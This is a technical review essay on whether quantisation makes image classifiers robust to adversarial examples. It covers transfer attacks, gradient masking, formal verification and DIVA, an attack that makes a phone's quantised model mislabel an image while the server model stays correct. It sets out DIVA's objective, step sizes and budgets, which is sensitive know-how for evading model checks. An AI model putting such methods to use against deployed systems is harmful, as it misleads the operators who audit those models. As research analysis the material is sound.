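ZOO has nearly the same objective as Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, but it estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It fooled the float network on all 1,000 test images used, but hardly affected the quantised networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred far better once Bernhard and colleagues raised κ, which sets how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. Its perturbations weren't much longer, averaging about 0.82 against ZOO's 0.72. The wrong label's lead seems to have mattered more than the size of the perturbation.

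Transfer was often considerable, though Bernhard and colleagues' description of it as generally poor is fair in comparison with the attacks' results on the float network. BIM reduced the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%, a loss of about 70% of its correct labels. Transfer was weaker on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, where BIM reduced the 4-bit network's accuracy from 95% to 53%.

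It's also unclear how much of the loss in transfer came from quantisation. Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately and did not compare the results with transfer between two separately trained float networks. Ravikumar and colleagues measured that transfer using PGD and a similar budget. Between float VGG11 networks that differed only in their random start, 58.57% of adversarial images transferred, or 83.04% when the networks included batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values. Bernhard and colleagues' networks are also plain stacks of convolutions with batch normalisation. The 70% for their 4-bit network lies between the two VGG11 figures, so separate training could account for much of the loss. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks were not identical.

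Rounded activations can't be the main cause either. Bernhard and colleagues also trained networks with only the weights quantised. BIM reduced accuracy to 27% for the 4-bit version and 33% for the 2-bit version, almost the same as when the activations were rounded too.

The 1-bit networks are the clearest case of failed transfer, and attacks transferred even less from 1-bit to float than from float to 1-bit. The float network correctly labelled 88% of the BIM images made against the fully 1-bit network, just below its accuracy on unaltered images. However, many of these images had not fooled the 1-bit network either, which still labelled 66% of them correctly.

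Ravikumar and colleagues compared ResNet18 and VGG11 networks with different precisions for weights and activations. The pattern of transfer depended so much on the architecture and the data set that they could not recommend any precision to attackers or defenders. Reducing the input image to one or two bits per colour value consistently lowered transfer, but an 8-bit model on a phone doesn't do this, since its input keeps about as many levels as an ordinary image file.

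Another study of transfer among quantised networks tested five attacks, including FGSM, the Boundary attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack. A follow-up by the same researchers, *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), reports that the last two had been highly effective in the earlier study when the images were made and tested on the same network, even a quantised one. This fits the explanation above, because stopping at a network's decision boundary is no disadvantage when that network is the target.

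### Transfer to eight bits

The low-precision results don't hold for the 8-bit models that phones usually run. Yang and colleagues tested 8-bit and coarser networks on ImageNet. They used the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that averages the gradients of successive steps, with a budget of 16 pixel levels. The table gives the success rates when the surrogate and target had the same architecture.

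| Surrogate | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Going from 32 bits to 8 lowered the attack's success rate by about one percentage point, far less than changing the architecture did. Images made against the float ResNet-18 fooled the float ResNet-34 only 83.3% of the time, and its 8-bit version 82.1%. For an attacker without the original model, not knowing the architecture is a much bigger obstacle than 8-bit rounding.

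The lower rows are hard to explain by rounding alone. Images made against the 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled the 5-bit version 98.1% of the time, while images made against the float version fooled it only 78.8% of the time, even though a 5-bit network represents its values much more finely than a 2-bit one and so should behave more like the float network. The networks seem to form two groups, with 32 and 8 bits in one and 5 bits or fewer in the other. A likely reason is that the networks within each group have similar weights because of how they were trained, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

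These results probably overstate how easily small perturbations transfer to an 8-bit phone model. The perturbation budget was large, at 16 levels. The 2021 phone experiment used perturbations of probably about one level and found a somewhat larger loss from quantisation. Yang and colleagues also simulated the quantised networks, using a method that spaces the representable values unevenly, whereas TensorFlow Lite spaces them evenly.

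### A surrogate trained at two precisions

Yang and colleagues designed Quantization Aware Attack for an attacker who knows neither the target's architecture nor its bit width. The attacker starts with a trained 2-bit network and trains it for one more pass through the data. On one batch of images the network rounds its activations to 2 bits, and on the next it leaves them in floating point. The training therefore tries to make both versions accurate at once, by minimising the sum of their losses:

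L(f₃₂(x), y) + L(f₂(x), y)

The weights stay at 2 bits throughout. Switching their precision as well would disrupt batch normalisation, which relies on stored averages and variances that differ greatly between 2-bit and 32-bit weights. The activations are rounded after batch normalisation, so switching their precision doesn't cause this problem.

The attack on the image alternates in the same way, following the gradient with rounded activations at one step and unrounded activations at the next. A perturbation that depends on a particular pattern of rounding is therefore likely to lose its effect at the next step. Yang and colleagues also describe a version for post-training quantisation that needs no extra training, but found it less powerful.

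The tests combined the ResNet-34 surrogate with six existing attacks and used 1,000 ImageNet images. The targets were nine simulated quantised networks: ResNet-50 and VGG-16 at 8, 4 and 2 bits, and MobileNetV2 at 8, 4 and 3 bits. For five of the attacks, the average success rate rose by 2.6 to 11.8 percentage points, with the largest gain for MIM, from 81.9% to 93.7%. Against the 8-bit MobileNetV2 alone, MIM rose from 75.5% to 93.2%. The sixth attack, Admix, gained 31.1 points from a starting average of only 63.9%.

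The method raised MIM's average success rate by 20.9 points against seven ordinary float networks, more than against the quantised ones, so its gains don't show that it specifically overcomes rounding. The better surrogate's gradients were also only slightly closer to those of the targets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.125 compared with 0.118.

Another explanation by Yang and colleagues fits these results better. They measured how much the surrogate's loss could drop if the adversarial image changed slightly. On their scale, this sensitivity was 71.8 for the float ResNet-34 and 27.5 for the retrained surrogate. Lower sensitivity means that the loss is flatter around the image, so the image still fools a target that differs a little from the surrogate, whether the difference comes from rounding, training or architecture. The ordinary 2-bit network scored 25.6, so the low precision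 probably caused most of the flattening and the alternating training added something else.

An attacker who has the original server model would gain little from the method against an 8-bit copy, at least with a large budget, because plain MIM already transferred 99% of the time. The method is more useful to an attacker who has to guess the architecture.

### Does Breaking TinyML contradict the earlier results?

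*Breaking TinyML* describes the good transfer from its float surrogates as contradicting earlier work. The surrogates were trained on an 8-bit target's outputs, and the tests used 1,000 images and a budget of 8 pixel levels. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit network and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the float version of the same network. The final accuracies differ by 2.2 points, about what chance alone would produce with 1,000 images.

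The attack was weaker on Visual Wake Words, a task in which the network decides whether a picture contains a person. Quantisation again made little difference. PGD reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%, and the float network's from 86.5% to 74.4%.

This agrees with the 8-bit results of Yang and colleagues. It doesn't really conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, whose quantised networks had at most 4 bits. It also doesn't clearly contradict *David and Goliath*, in which transfer to 8-bit models depended on the attack and the model. FGSM and PGD, the two attacks in *Breaking TinyML*, don't stop at the decision boundary, so they should transfer well.

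The surrogates probably gained little from learning from the quantised target itself. On CIFAR-10, they agreed with the 8-bit network on 82.7% to 83.8% of images, and surrogates trained on the float network's answers agreed with it on 83.0% to 83.4%. In both cases the surrogate gave a different label on about one image in six. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes far fewer labels than that, so it would add little to the existing mismatch.

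The difference was in the performance of rival attacks, several of which did much worse when run directly on 8-bit networks. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their own attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware.

The 8-bit targets in *Breaking TinyML* were small networks for microcontrollers, and a phone would normally run a larger network. On three Nucleo development boards, the queries needed to train a CIFAR-10 surrogate would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours.

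## Does quantisation make a classifier robust or only harder to attack?

Quantisation to 8 bits mostly makes a classifier harder to attack and adds little robustness. Some attacks fail on 8-bit models because rounding hides the gradient, but other attacks still find very small changes to an image that fool these models. One- and two-bit networks can require larger perturbations, but tests with common attacks overstate their robustness.

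### Three quantities under one name

"Robustness" can mean three things in these studies. Some researchers measure how often images made against another model, usually the float original, fool the quantised one. Others attack the quantised model directly and measure how often they succeed. What a developer would most like to know is the distance from an image to the nearest one that the model misclassifies. For an image x with correct label y and a model f, this is

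d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ its size. A successful attack shows that d(x) is no larger than the perturbation it found. A failed attack shows nothing, because a better one might have succeeded. Only a proof or an exhaustive search can establish that no closer misclassified image exists.

An attack made directly on the target model should succeed at least as often as one transferred from a different model. If transferred images fool the target more often at the same budget, the direct attack must be missing adversarial examples. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

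### How rounding hides the gradient

Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so one layer of rounded activations makes the whole gradient zero. FGSM would then return the original image, since the sign of zero is zero.

Attacks that estimate the gradient from the model's scores run into the same staircase. ZOO, for example, uses

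∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only pixel value i. With h at 0.0001 and an integer softmax's steps of 1/256, the estimate is zero unless the output happens to cross a step, and then it leaps to about 20.

The standard repair is the straight-through estimator, which Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write as

y = x + stop_gradient[ Quantize(x) − x ]

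The stop_gradient function makes the software treat the bracket as a constant during backpropagation. In the forward pass, the two x's cancel and y is the rounded value. In the backward pass, only the x outside the bracket contributes to the gradient, and its slope is 1. An attacker can therefore run PGD on a floating-point simulation of the integer model that includes the rounding.

Treating the rounding function as a straight line is reasonable at 8 bits, where the largest rounding error within the activation range is about 0.2% of that range. At 2 bits the largest error is about 17%, so the estimated gradient is much less reliable.

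Rounding only the weights does not make the output a step function of the image, because the weights stay constant during an attack. Accordingly, Bernhard and colleagues saw masking when they rounded activations but not when they rounded only weights. With 1-bit weights, however, masking can have another cause. Gupta and Ajanthan (*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, 2020) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8 pixel levels. The attack reduced a float ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy but left a version with 1-bit weights at 27%. Using the best of 20 random starts for each image lowered that only to 18%. Yet images made against the float network fooled the 1-bit network more often than images made by attacking the 1-bit network directly.

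Gupta and Ajanthan traced the apparent robustness of 1-bit networks to the size of their scores. The loss gradient is the product of how fast the scores change with the image and how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. In a classifier with two labels, if the right label's score is 20 higher than the other's, its probability is about two billionths below 1, and the gradient almost disappears. Multiplying both scores by 0.1 reduces the difference to 2 and puts the probability 0.12 below 1, without changing which label the model picks. With a suitable multiplier, attacks on the 1-bit networks succeeded almost every time.

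Lin and colleagues found masking in an earlier defence that rounds activations after a tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. They rebuilt the defence in a 2-bit ResNet-18 and trained both this network and a float one on PGD images. Under direct PGD, the defended network kept 71.0% accuracy and the float one 50.5%. Under images made against a separate VGG-16 network, the defended network kept only 61.6%, against 65.6% for the float one. The defence had blocked the direct attack but made the model slightly easier to fool by transfer. When they replaced the tanh with ReLU6, which clips activations to between 0 and 6, both the sign of masking and the apparent gain disappeared.

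### Ten attacks on three small networks

*David and Goliath* makes the fullest case that quantisation adds robustness. The researchers tested three small convolutional networks: a ResNet-8 trained on CIFAR-10, one that detects people in pictures, and one that recognises diseases of coffee plants. After training, they quantised each network to 16-bit and 8-bit integers for TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's runtime for microcontrollers. They used Nucleo development boards rather than phones.

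Six of the ten attacks need gradients. The researchers ran those only on the float networks and tested the resulting images on the integer ones, arguing that exact gradients cannot be computed for this integer format. They ran the other four, including two versions of the Square attack, on the integer networks as well. They tuned every attack on the float network and kept the same settings for the integer networks, which puts the attacks on integer networks at a disadvantage.

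The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the networks still labelled correctly. Without an attack, the float network labelled 88.3% correctly and the 8-bit one 87.5%. The Square attack adds random coloured squares and keeps those that raise the model's error. GeoDA uses the model's predicted labels to estimate the direction of the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | Output it uses | Float, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred from float |
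|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limit on total length | Scores | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, limit per pixel value | Scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | Label | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Label | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

All three attacks that use scores fooled the 8-bit network more often with images transferred from another network than when run on it directly, which is a sign of gradient masking. ZOO didn't change any pixels when run directly. The Square attack with a limit on the change to each pixel value had a success rate at least 50 percentage points higher by transfer, so the direct attack missed adversarial examples within the same limit for at least half of all the images. The attacks that use only labels worked about as well on the 8-bit network as on the floating-point one.

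The researchers acknowledge the gradient masking. They estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and found that 88% of the gradient entries were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 73% for the 16-bit network and 70% for the float network. The high figure for the float network suggests that the estimation method itself lost much of the information.

*David and Goliath* also concludes that quantisation moves images farther from the decision boundary. The Boundary attack needed perturbations with an average length of 1.38 on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.19 on the float one. On the coffee network, the averages were 25.56 for the 8-bit version and 7.15 for the float version.

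The study's own transfer results are evidence against this conclusion. One transfer attack used a version of Carlini and Wagner's method that limits the largest pixel change. Run on the float network, it reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.6% with an average perturbation length of only 0.26, and the 8-bit coffee network's to 3.3% with an average length of 2.42. For most images, a misclassified version therefore probably lies five to ten times closer to the original than the Boundary attack found. The Boundary attack's long perturbations show that it searched badly on 8-bit networks, perhaps because rounding removed its small steps.

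The other evidence for a greater distance comes from DeepFool, run on the float network. The float CIFAR-10 network classified 6.6% of the resulting images correctly, the 16-bit network 46.1% and the 8-bit network 78.4%. But the changes DeepFool made had an average length of only 0.08, or about 0.4 of a pixel level for each of the 3,072 pixel values if inputs run from 0 to 1. The researchers rounded each image to the integer network's input format, which at 8 bits would delete most changes that small, as saving an image file does. At 16 bits the changes survive, and about half the images went back to the right label, as expected for images on a boundary that has shifted slightly.

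Stronger attacks left much less of a difference. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduced the float network to 7.1% accuracy, and the same images reduced the 8-bit one to 9.8%. The 8-bit result is also hard to reconcile with the study's gradient measurements. After converting the integer networks back to floating point, the researchers found a cosine of 0.00 between the float and 8-bit gradients on CIFAR-10, and images made with unrelated gradients should not transfer so well.

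*Breaking TinyML* criticises the study for applying existing attacks without looking for weaknesses specific to the hardware. The study also omits a more basic test, a gradient attack on a simulation of the integer model.

### Longer perturbations on the quantised network

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* includes gradient attacks on simulated networks with 1 to 16 bits. The researchers trained each network from scratch with DoReFa-Net, a method that rounds weights and activations during training and uses a straight-through estimator. They left the first and last layers unrounded. For each test they took 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly and averaged three runs. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 pixel levels), and under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

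| Bits | FGSM accuracy | Carlini and Wagner accuracy | Average length of Carlini and Wagner's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (float) | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.111 |
| 16 | 36.7% | 0.0% | 0.112 |
| 12 | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.102 |
| 8 | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.155 |
| 4 | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.249 |
| 2 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.360 |
| 1 | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.822 |

FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack give opposite rankings of the quantised networks. The 16-bit network is the most robust under FGSM and the 1-bit network the least, but the 1-bit network is the most robust when judged by the length of the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack produces. Rounding to 16 bits is so fine that it can hardly explain a gain of 25 points under FGSM. Differences in training are a more likely cause, because DoReFa-Net also changes how the network limits its weights and activations.

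The researchers attribute FGSM's weaker results to gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the scores before the softmax, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that Gupta and Ajanthan described. It made the network misclassify nearly every image at every bit width.

They nevertheless conclude that quantisation offers some protection, because the perturbations are longer. This is fair at 1 bit, where the average perturbation, spread over the image, is about 3.8 pixel levels per value, against 0.5 for the float network. At 8 bits it is 0.7, 40% more than for the float network but still far too small to see. These lengths are also only upper limits on the true distance to the decision boundary. The researchers set κ to 5, which takes the attack past the boundary, and the extra length this needs depends on the size of each network's scores.

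The Boundary attack on the same 8-bit network shows how loose such limits can be. After 12 iterations, its images were on average 2.904 from the originals, almost 19 times as far as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

On handwritten digits, by contrast, a small convolutional network did seem to become more robust when quantised. Carlini and Wagner's attack left the float version at 3.7% accuracy, the 8-bit version at 19.0% and the 1-bit version at 52.6%. Since the attack ran for only 25 iterations per search, it may have failed on some images because the search stopped too early.

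### When rounding helps the attacker

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same attack on the same data set. They trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many filters per layer, and rounded its activations to between 1 and 5 bits. Under FGSM with a budget of 8 levels, the float network kept 39.3% accuracy, the 5-bit version 30.2% and the 4-bit version 19.0%. On unaltered images the 5-bit version was only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the float one, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed its greater vulnerability to the attack.

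To find the cause, they compared the activations of 128 clean images with those of their adversarial versions after the first convolutional layer. They measured

D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A holds the clean activations and A′ the perturbed ones. Rounding to 3 bits made D smaller when the budget was below about 3 levels and larger when it was above. With 3 bits and a range from 0 to 6, each step is 0.86 wide, so small changes often vanish.

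Rounding should reduce an image perturbation of a few levels, but the perturbation grows as it passes through the network. If each layer enlarged the relative difference by a fifth, 28 layers would enlarge it about 165 times. By the deeper layers, the perturbation is large enough that rounding adds to it. Lin and colleagues found that this growth was stronger with fewer bits.

Their remedy, also called Defensive Quantization, limits the growth during training. A layer has a Lipschitz constant of k if it never enlarges the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of k. The constants of successive layers multiply, so the method tries to keep each one at or below 1. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

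L = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W is a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty for a layer is zero when multiplying by W leaves every vector's length unchanged, and β scales the penalties. With β = 0.001, the 4-bit network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 19.0% to 49.8%. The float network also improved, to 49.1%, so most of the gain came from the penalty and little from rounding.

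PGD overcame most of this protection. At a budget of 8 levels, it left the ordinary float network with 1% accuracy and a 1-bit network trained by the new method with 4%. At 2 levels, they kept 56% and 62%. Under transferred PGD images with a budget of 8 levels, the 1-bit network kept 50% accuracy, compared with 64% for the ordinary float network. These CIFAR-10 results don't fully support Lin and colleagues' claim that their method consistently improves resistance to transferred images. The method helped in both tests when they combined it with training on adversarial images.

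The PGD results also weaken the original comparison. PGD can reduce the float network to 1% accuracy, so its 39.3% under FGSM mostly reflects a weak attack, and quantisation has almost no robustness to remove at that budget. Differences between bit widths can only appear at smaller budgets. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested several budgets with FGSM, PGD, MIM and AutoAttack. Its 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than float ones under small perturbations, then lost it faster as the budget grew. It also found that adversarial patches, which make large changes to a small area of the image, still transferred well between bit widths.

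### What proofs show about small networks

Formal verification translates the network's exact integer arithmetic into a logical formula. A solver then either finds a misclassified image within the perturbation budget or proves that there is none. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) used this method in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* to show that robustness doesn't always rise or fall consistently as the number of bits increases.

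Simple rounding can produce such reversals. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary place, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If a network assigns one label to values above 0.3 and another to values below it, rounding 5/16 to one or three places leaves the label unchanged, but rounding it to two places changes the label.

Giacobbe and colleagues then verified an 890-neuron classifier of handwritten digits that they had quantised after training. They allowed each pixel to change by one level for 200 images and by two levels for another 100. The table covers the 244 images for which every method finished in time.

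| Bits | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Real-valued | 94.7% | 91.4% |

Averaged over the images, robustness did not fall as the number of bits rose, but some individual images were safe at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. The two columns differ by 3.3 percentage points both at 8 bits and for the real-valued network. The 8-bit network lost some ordinary accuracy, but the images it labelled correctly were about as safe as before.

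The same experiment shows that a network can resist transferred attacks without being robust. About 20 images were vulnerable in both the real-valued and the 10-bit network, yet 20% of the attacks found on the real-valued network failed on the 10-bit one, even though other perturbations within the budget would have fooled it. At 8 bits, 10% failed. A gradient attack designed for quantised networks found all but two of the vulnerable images at 8 bits and all of them at 10 bits, so gradient masking had little effect on it.

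*QEBVerif* (2022) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a network on sets of 30 verification tasks, a small sample. It speculates that using fewer bits may make a network less robust because coarse rounding can magnify a perturbation in the hidden layers.

Networks the size of MobileNetV2 are far too large for proofs of this kind. The median check of the 890-neuron network took 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits, and each additional bit roughly doubled the time. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, every check at 7 bits or more timed out. Faster methods have since appeared, but *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the same problem for real-valued networks.

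### Eight bits compared with one or two

For networks of practical size, the best evidence comes from running a good gradient attack directly on the 8-bit model and comparing it with an attack transferred from the float model. Such tests seem to be rare in recent work on ordinary image classifiers. *AERIAL* (2026) made the comparison for networks that classify brain recordings. Direct attacks reduced the accuracy of simulated 8-bit networks to 22.57% after post-training quantisation and 22.52% after quantisation-aware training. Perturbations made on the float network reduced their accuracy to 22.78% and 22.70%, and that of the float network to 22.83%. The direct attacks were slightly more effective than the transferred ones, as expected when there is no gradient masking.

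Those networks were simulations, but the researchers also ran 8-bit versions on a small Jetson computer using TensorRT, Nvidia's inference engine. The simulated and real versions of one network gave the same label for 97.8% of the attacked brain recordings, and their accuracy under PGD differed by 0.2 percentage points. This agreement may not carry over exactly to photographs. For images, ordinary PGD succeeded against int8 models more than 98% of the time in the study behind DIVA, an attack meant to fool only the quantised copy of a model.

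An ordinary int8 classifier therefore has little protection against an attacker who can simulate it. Attackers who estimate gradients from rounded scores may fail, and those who transfer images that barely cross the float model's boundary will often fail too, but neither failure means the classifier is robust. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models on edge devices, claims that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantised targets than against full-precision ones. The 8-bit results don't support that, since transferred attacks usually succeeded slightly less often when the target was quantised.

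Quantising a network to one or two bits can change it enough that an attacker needs a larger perturbation, though the effect depends on how the network was trained, and part of the apparent gain is gradient masking. Few of these results apply to phones. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports that in 2024 TensorFlow's optimisation toolkit let developers train layers at lower bit widths, but that the finished model still ran at 8 bits.

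## Can an image fool the phone's copy of a model and not the server's?

Yes, an attacker can make an image that the phone's quantised copy mislabels while the server's float model still labels it correctly. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, designed DIVA (differential evasive attack) to do this. When the attacker had both models, DIVA succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of ImageNet test images. These tests simulated the quantised model on a server rather than running it on a phone.

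Such images are a problem for a company that checks reported errors only on its server model. Suppose a user complains that an app mislabelled a photo. An engineer runs the photo through the server model, gets the right label, and may blame the app or the user. An ordinary adversarial image would often fool the server model too, so the engineer would see the error. According to Hao and colleagues, companies usually check only the original model, because it can have thousands of adapted versions for different phones and cameras.

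### Disagreement without an attack

A model and its quantised copy disagree on some pictures even when nobody has altered them. Hao and colleagues compared ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121 with 8-bit versions of each. Quantisation lowered accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, but only one of the two versions was right on 6.3% to 8.1% of the images. With ResNet50, 1,510 images went from right to wrong and 925 from wrong to right, out of a total of 30,000 implied by the percentages. These 2,435 changes make up the 8.1%, but accuracy fell by only 2 points because the net loss was 585 images.

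Those 8-bit models had gone through quantisation-aware training. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured post-training quantisation on 7,854 images, using ordinary computer processors. Converting a model to LiteRT without quantising it changed no labels. LiteRT's 8-bit ResNet50 changed 2.42% of the labels, and accuracy fell by 0.42 points. In one typical case, the original model gave golden retriever 14% and cocker spaniel 12%, and the 8-bit copy reversed the order. Two 8-bit copies of the same ResNet50, made with different sample images, gave different labels for 1.60% of the pictures.

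Most of these changes affect images near the decision boundary. When LiteRT quantised DeiT, a small vision transformer, 84% of the changed labels were on the tenth of images where the original model's top two labels had the closest scores. But *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports 226 disagreements on CIFAR-10 images where the top label led by more than 95 percentage points, all involving TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit models. The paper also reports that degraded images usually cause more disagreement. Adding fog to handwritten digits raised one small network's disagreements from 14 to 542 in 10,000.

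A search can easily find images on which the original and compressed models disagree if the size of the change doesn't matter. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that repeatedly adds noise or blur to an image, or changes some of its pixels, and keeps the changes that widen the gap between the two models' confidences. For all 21 pairs of models tested, it found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 25 queries on average. But it set no perturbation budget, and it also counted cases in which the original model was the one that failed.

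### How DIVA separates the two models

DIVA looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximises

p_original(y) − c · p_quantised(y)

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the correct label y, and c is a constant, normally 1. The first term rewards the attacker for keeping the original model right, and the second for making the quantised model doubt the same label.

The attack runs PGD, but each step follows the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities instead of the gradient of the loss. It starts from an unaltered image that both models label correctly and takes up to 20 steps of one pixel level each, within a budget of 8 levels. If the starting pixels are whole numbers, steps of one level keep them whole, so saving the result as a PNG should lose little.

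An example with two pixel values shows why this works. Suppose that raising the first by one level lowers the correct label's probability by 0.0003 in the quantised model and by 0.0001 in the original. For the second value, the figures are swapped. PGD aimed at the quantised model would raise both values, and the probability would fall by 0.0004 in both models. DIVA would raise the first and lower the second, so the probability would fall by 0.0002 in the quantised model and rise by 0.0002 in the original. An image has many thousands of such values, so slight differences between the models can add up to different labels. If the two models were identical and c were 1, the objective would always be zero and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

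The constant c sets the balance between fooling the copy and protecting the original. In the example, DIVA would raise both values with c at 10, as PGD does, but lower both with c at 0.1, because protecting the original then counts for more. In the ImageNet tests, the best value tried was 10 for ResNet50, 1 for MobileNet and 0.1 for DenseNet121. Hao and colleagues chose 1 as the default because it gave the highest average success.

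Their main example is a photograph of a pineapple. Before the attack, the original ResNet50 gave "pineapple" a probability of 100.0% and the quantised model gave it 98.5%, so the objective was 0.015. After the attack, the original still gave "pineapple" 76.1%, but the quantised model gave 79.2% to "cairn", a man-made pile of stones, which left at most 20.8% for "pineapple". The objective therefore rose to at least 0.553, although a person would see no difference between the two pictures.

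The disagreements DIVA causes are unlike most ordinary ones, where the original model was already unsure. Averaged over the test images, the two models' probabilities for the correct label differed by 7.9 percentage points before the attack and by 56.6 to 72.4 points after DIVA, depending on the network. PGD produced a difference of only 18.6 to 25 points.

Methods for fooling one model but not another predate DIVA. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a 2019 method for making face images that an "enemy" recogniser gets wrong and a "friend" still gets right. In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020), Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues changed random pixels to increase the difference between two models' outputs, without using gradients. DIVA applied the idea to a model and its own compressed copy, which are far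 more alike than two separately trained networks.

### Results on ImageNet

Hao and colleagues tested each attack on 3,000 images that all the models had labelled correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the quantised model gave a wrong label and the original still gave the right one. The ranges cover the three networks.

| Attack | Models the attacker has | Only the quantised model fooled |
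|---|---|---|
| PGD | Quantised | 30.2% to 50.9% |
| DIVA | Both | 92.3% to 97% |
| DIVA | Quantised | 71.1% to 96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither | 30.3% to 77.2% |

PGD fooled the quantised models on 98.4% to 98.7% of images, and DIVA fooled them on 95.1% to 97.0%. PGD's figures for fooling the quantised model alone are low because it often fooled the original as well. With ResNet50, it fooled the quantised model on 98.7% of images and the quantised model alone on about 41%, so roughly 58% of the images fooled both. DIVA's success rate against the quantised models was 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points lower than PGD's, but the original still classified almost all of DIVA's images correctly.

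An attacker who has only the phone's model can build a substitute for the original. Hao and colleagues did this by distillation, training a float network to reproduce the quantised model's outputs on 12,811 images. They then ran DIVA on the quantised model and the substitute, and tested the resulting images on the original, with success rates of 71.1% to 96.2%. The attack would probably succeed less often against a privately trained model, because the substitute and the original in these tests were closely related from the start. Hao and colleagues had made the originals by fine-tuning TensorFlow's public models, and where possible they started the substitute from TensorFlow's public ImageNet weights.

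An attacker who has neither model needs two substitutes, one float and one quantised. In that setting, DIVA's lowest success rate was 30.3%, about the same as PGD's lowest. A stricter measure also required the quantised model's wrong label to be outside the original model's five most likely labels. By that measure, DIVA did worse than PGD, succeeding on only 17.6% to 21% of images. When the attacker had both models, DIVA's success rate on the same measure was 2.6 to 4.2 times PGD's.

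PGD's rates in the table are still high compared with an earlier trial by Tian and colleagues. They made adversarial images of handwritten digits with FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the original and compressed models labelled only 18.6 in 10,000 differently on average. The rate was probably this low because quantising a small digit network barely changes it. Two of the paper's 8-bit networks gave different labels from their originals on only 5 and 9 of 10,000 unaltered test images.

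### Pruned models, faces and adversarial training

Pruning compresses a network by setting its least important weights to zero. Hao and colleagues pruned the same three networks to a third of their size, with and without quantising them afterwards. The pruned versions classified 17.1% to 33.5% of unaltered images differently from the originals, a far higher share than for the quantised versions. In every test, DIVA fooled the compressed model but not the original on at least 97.8% of images, even on the stricter count. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's than it had been with quantisation alone, probably because the pruned models differed so much from the originals that an attack on one often failed on the other.

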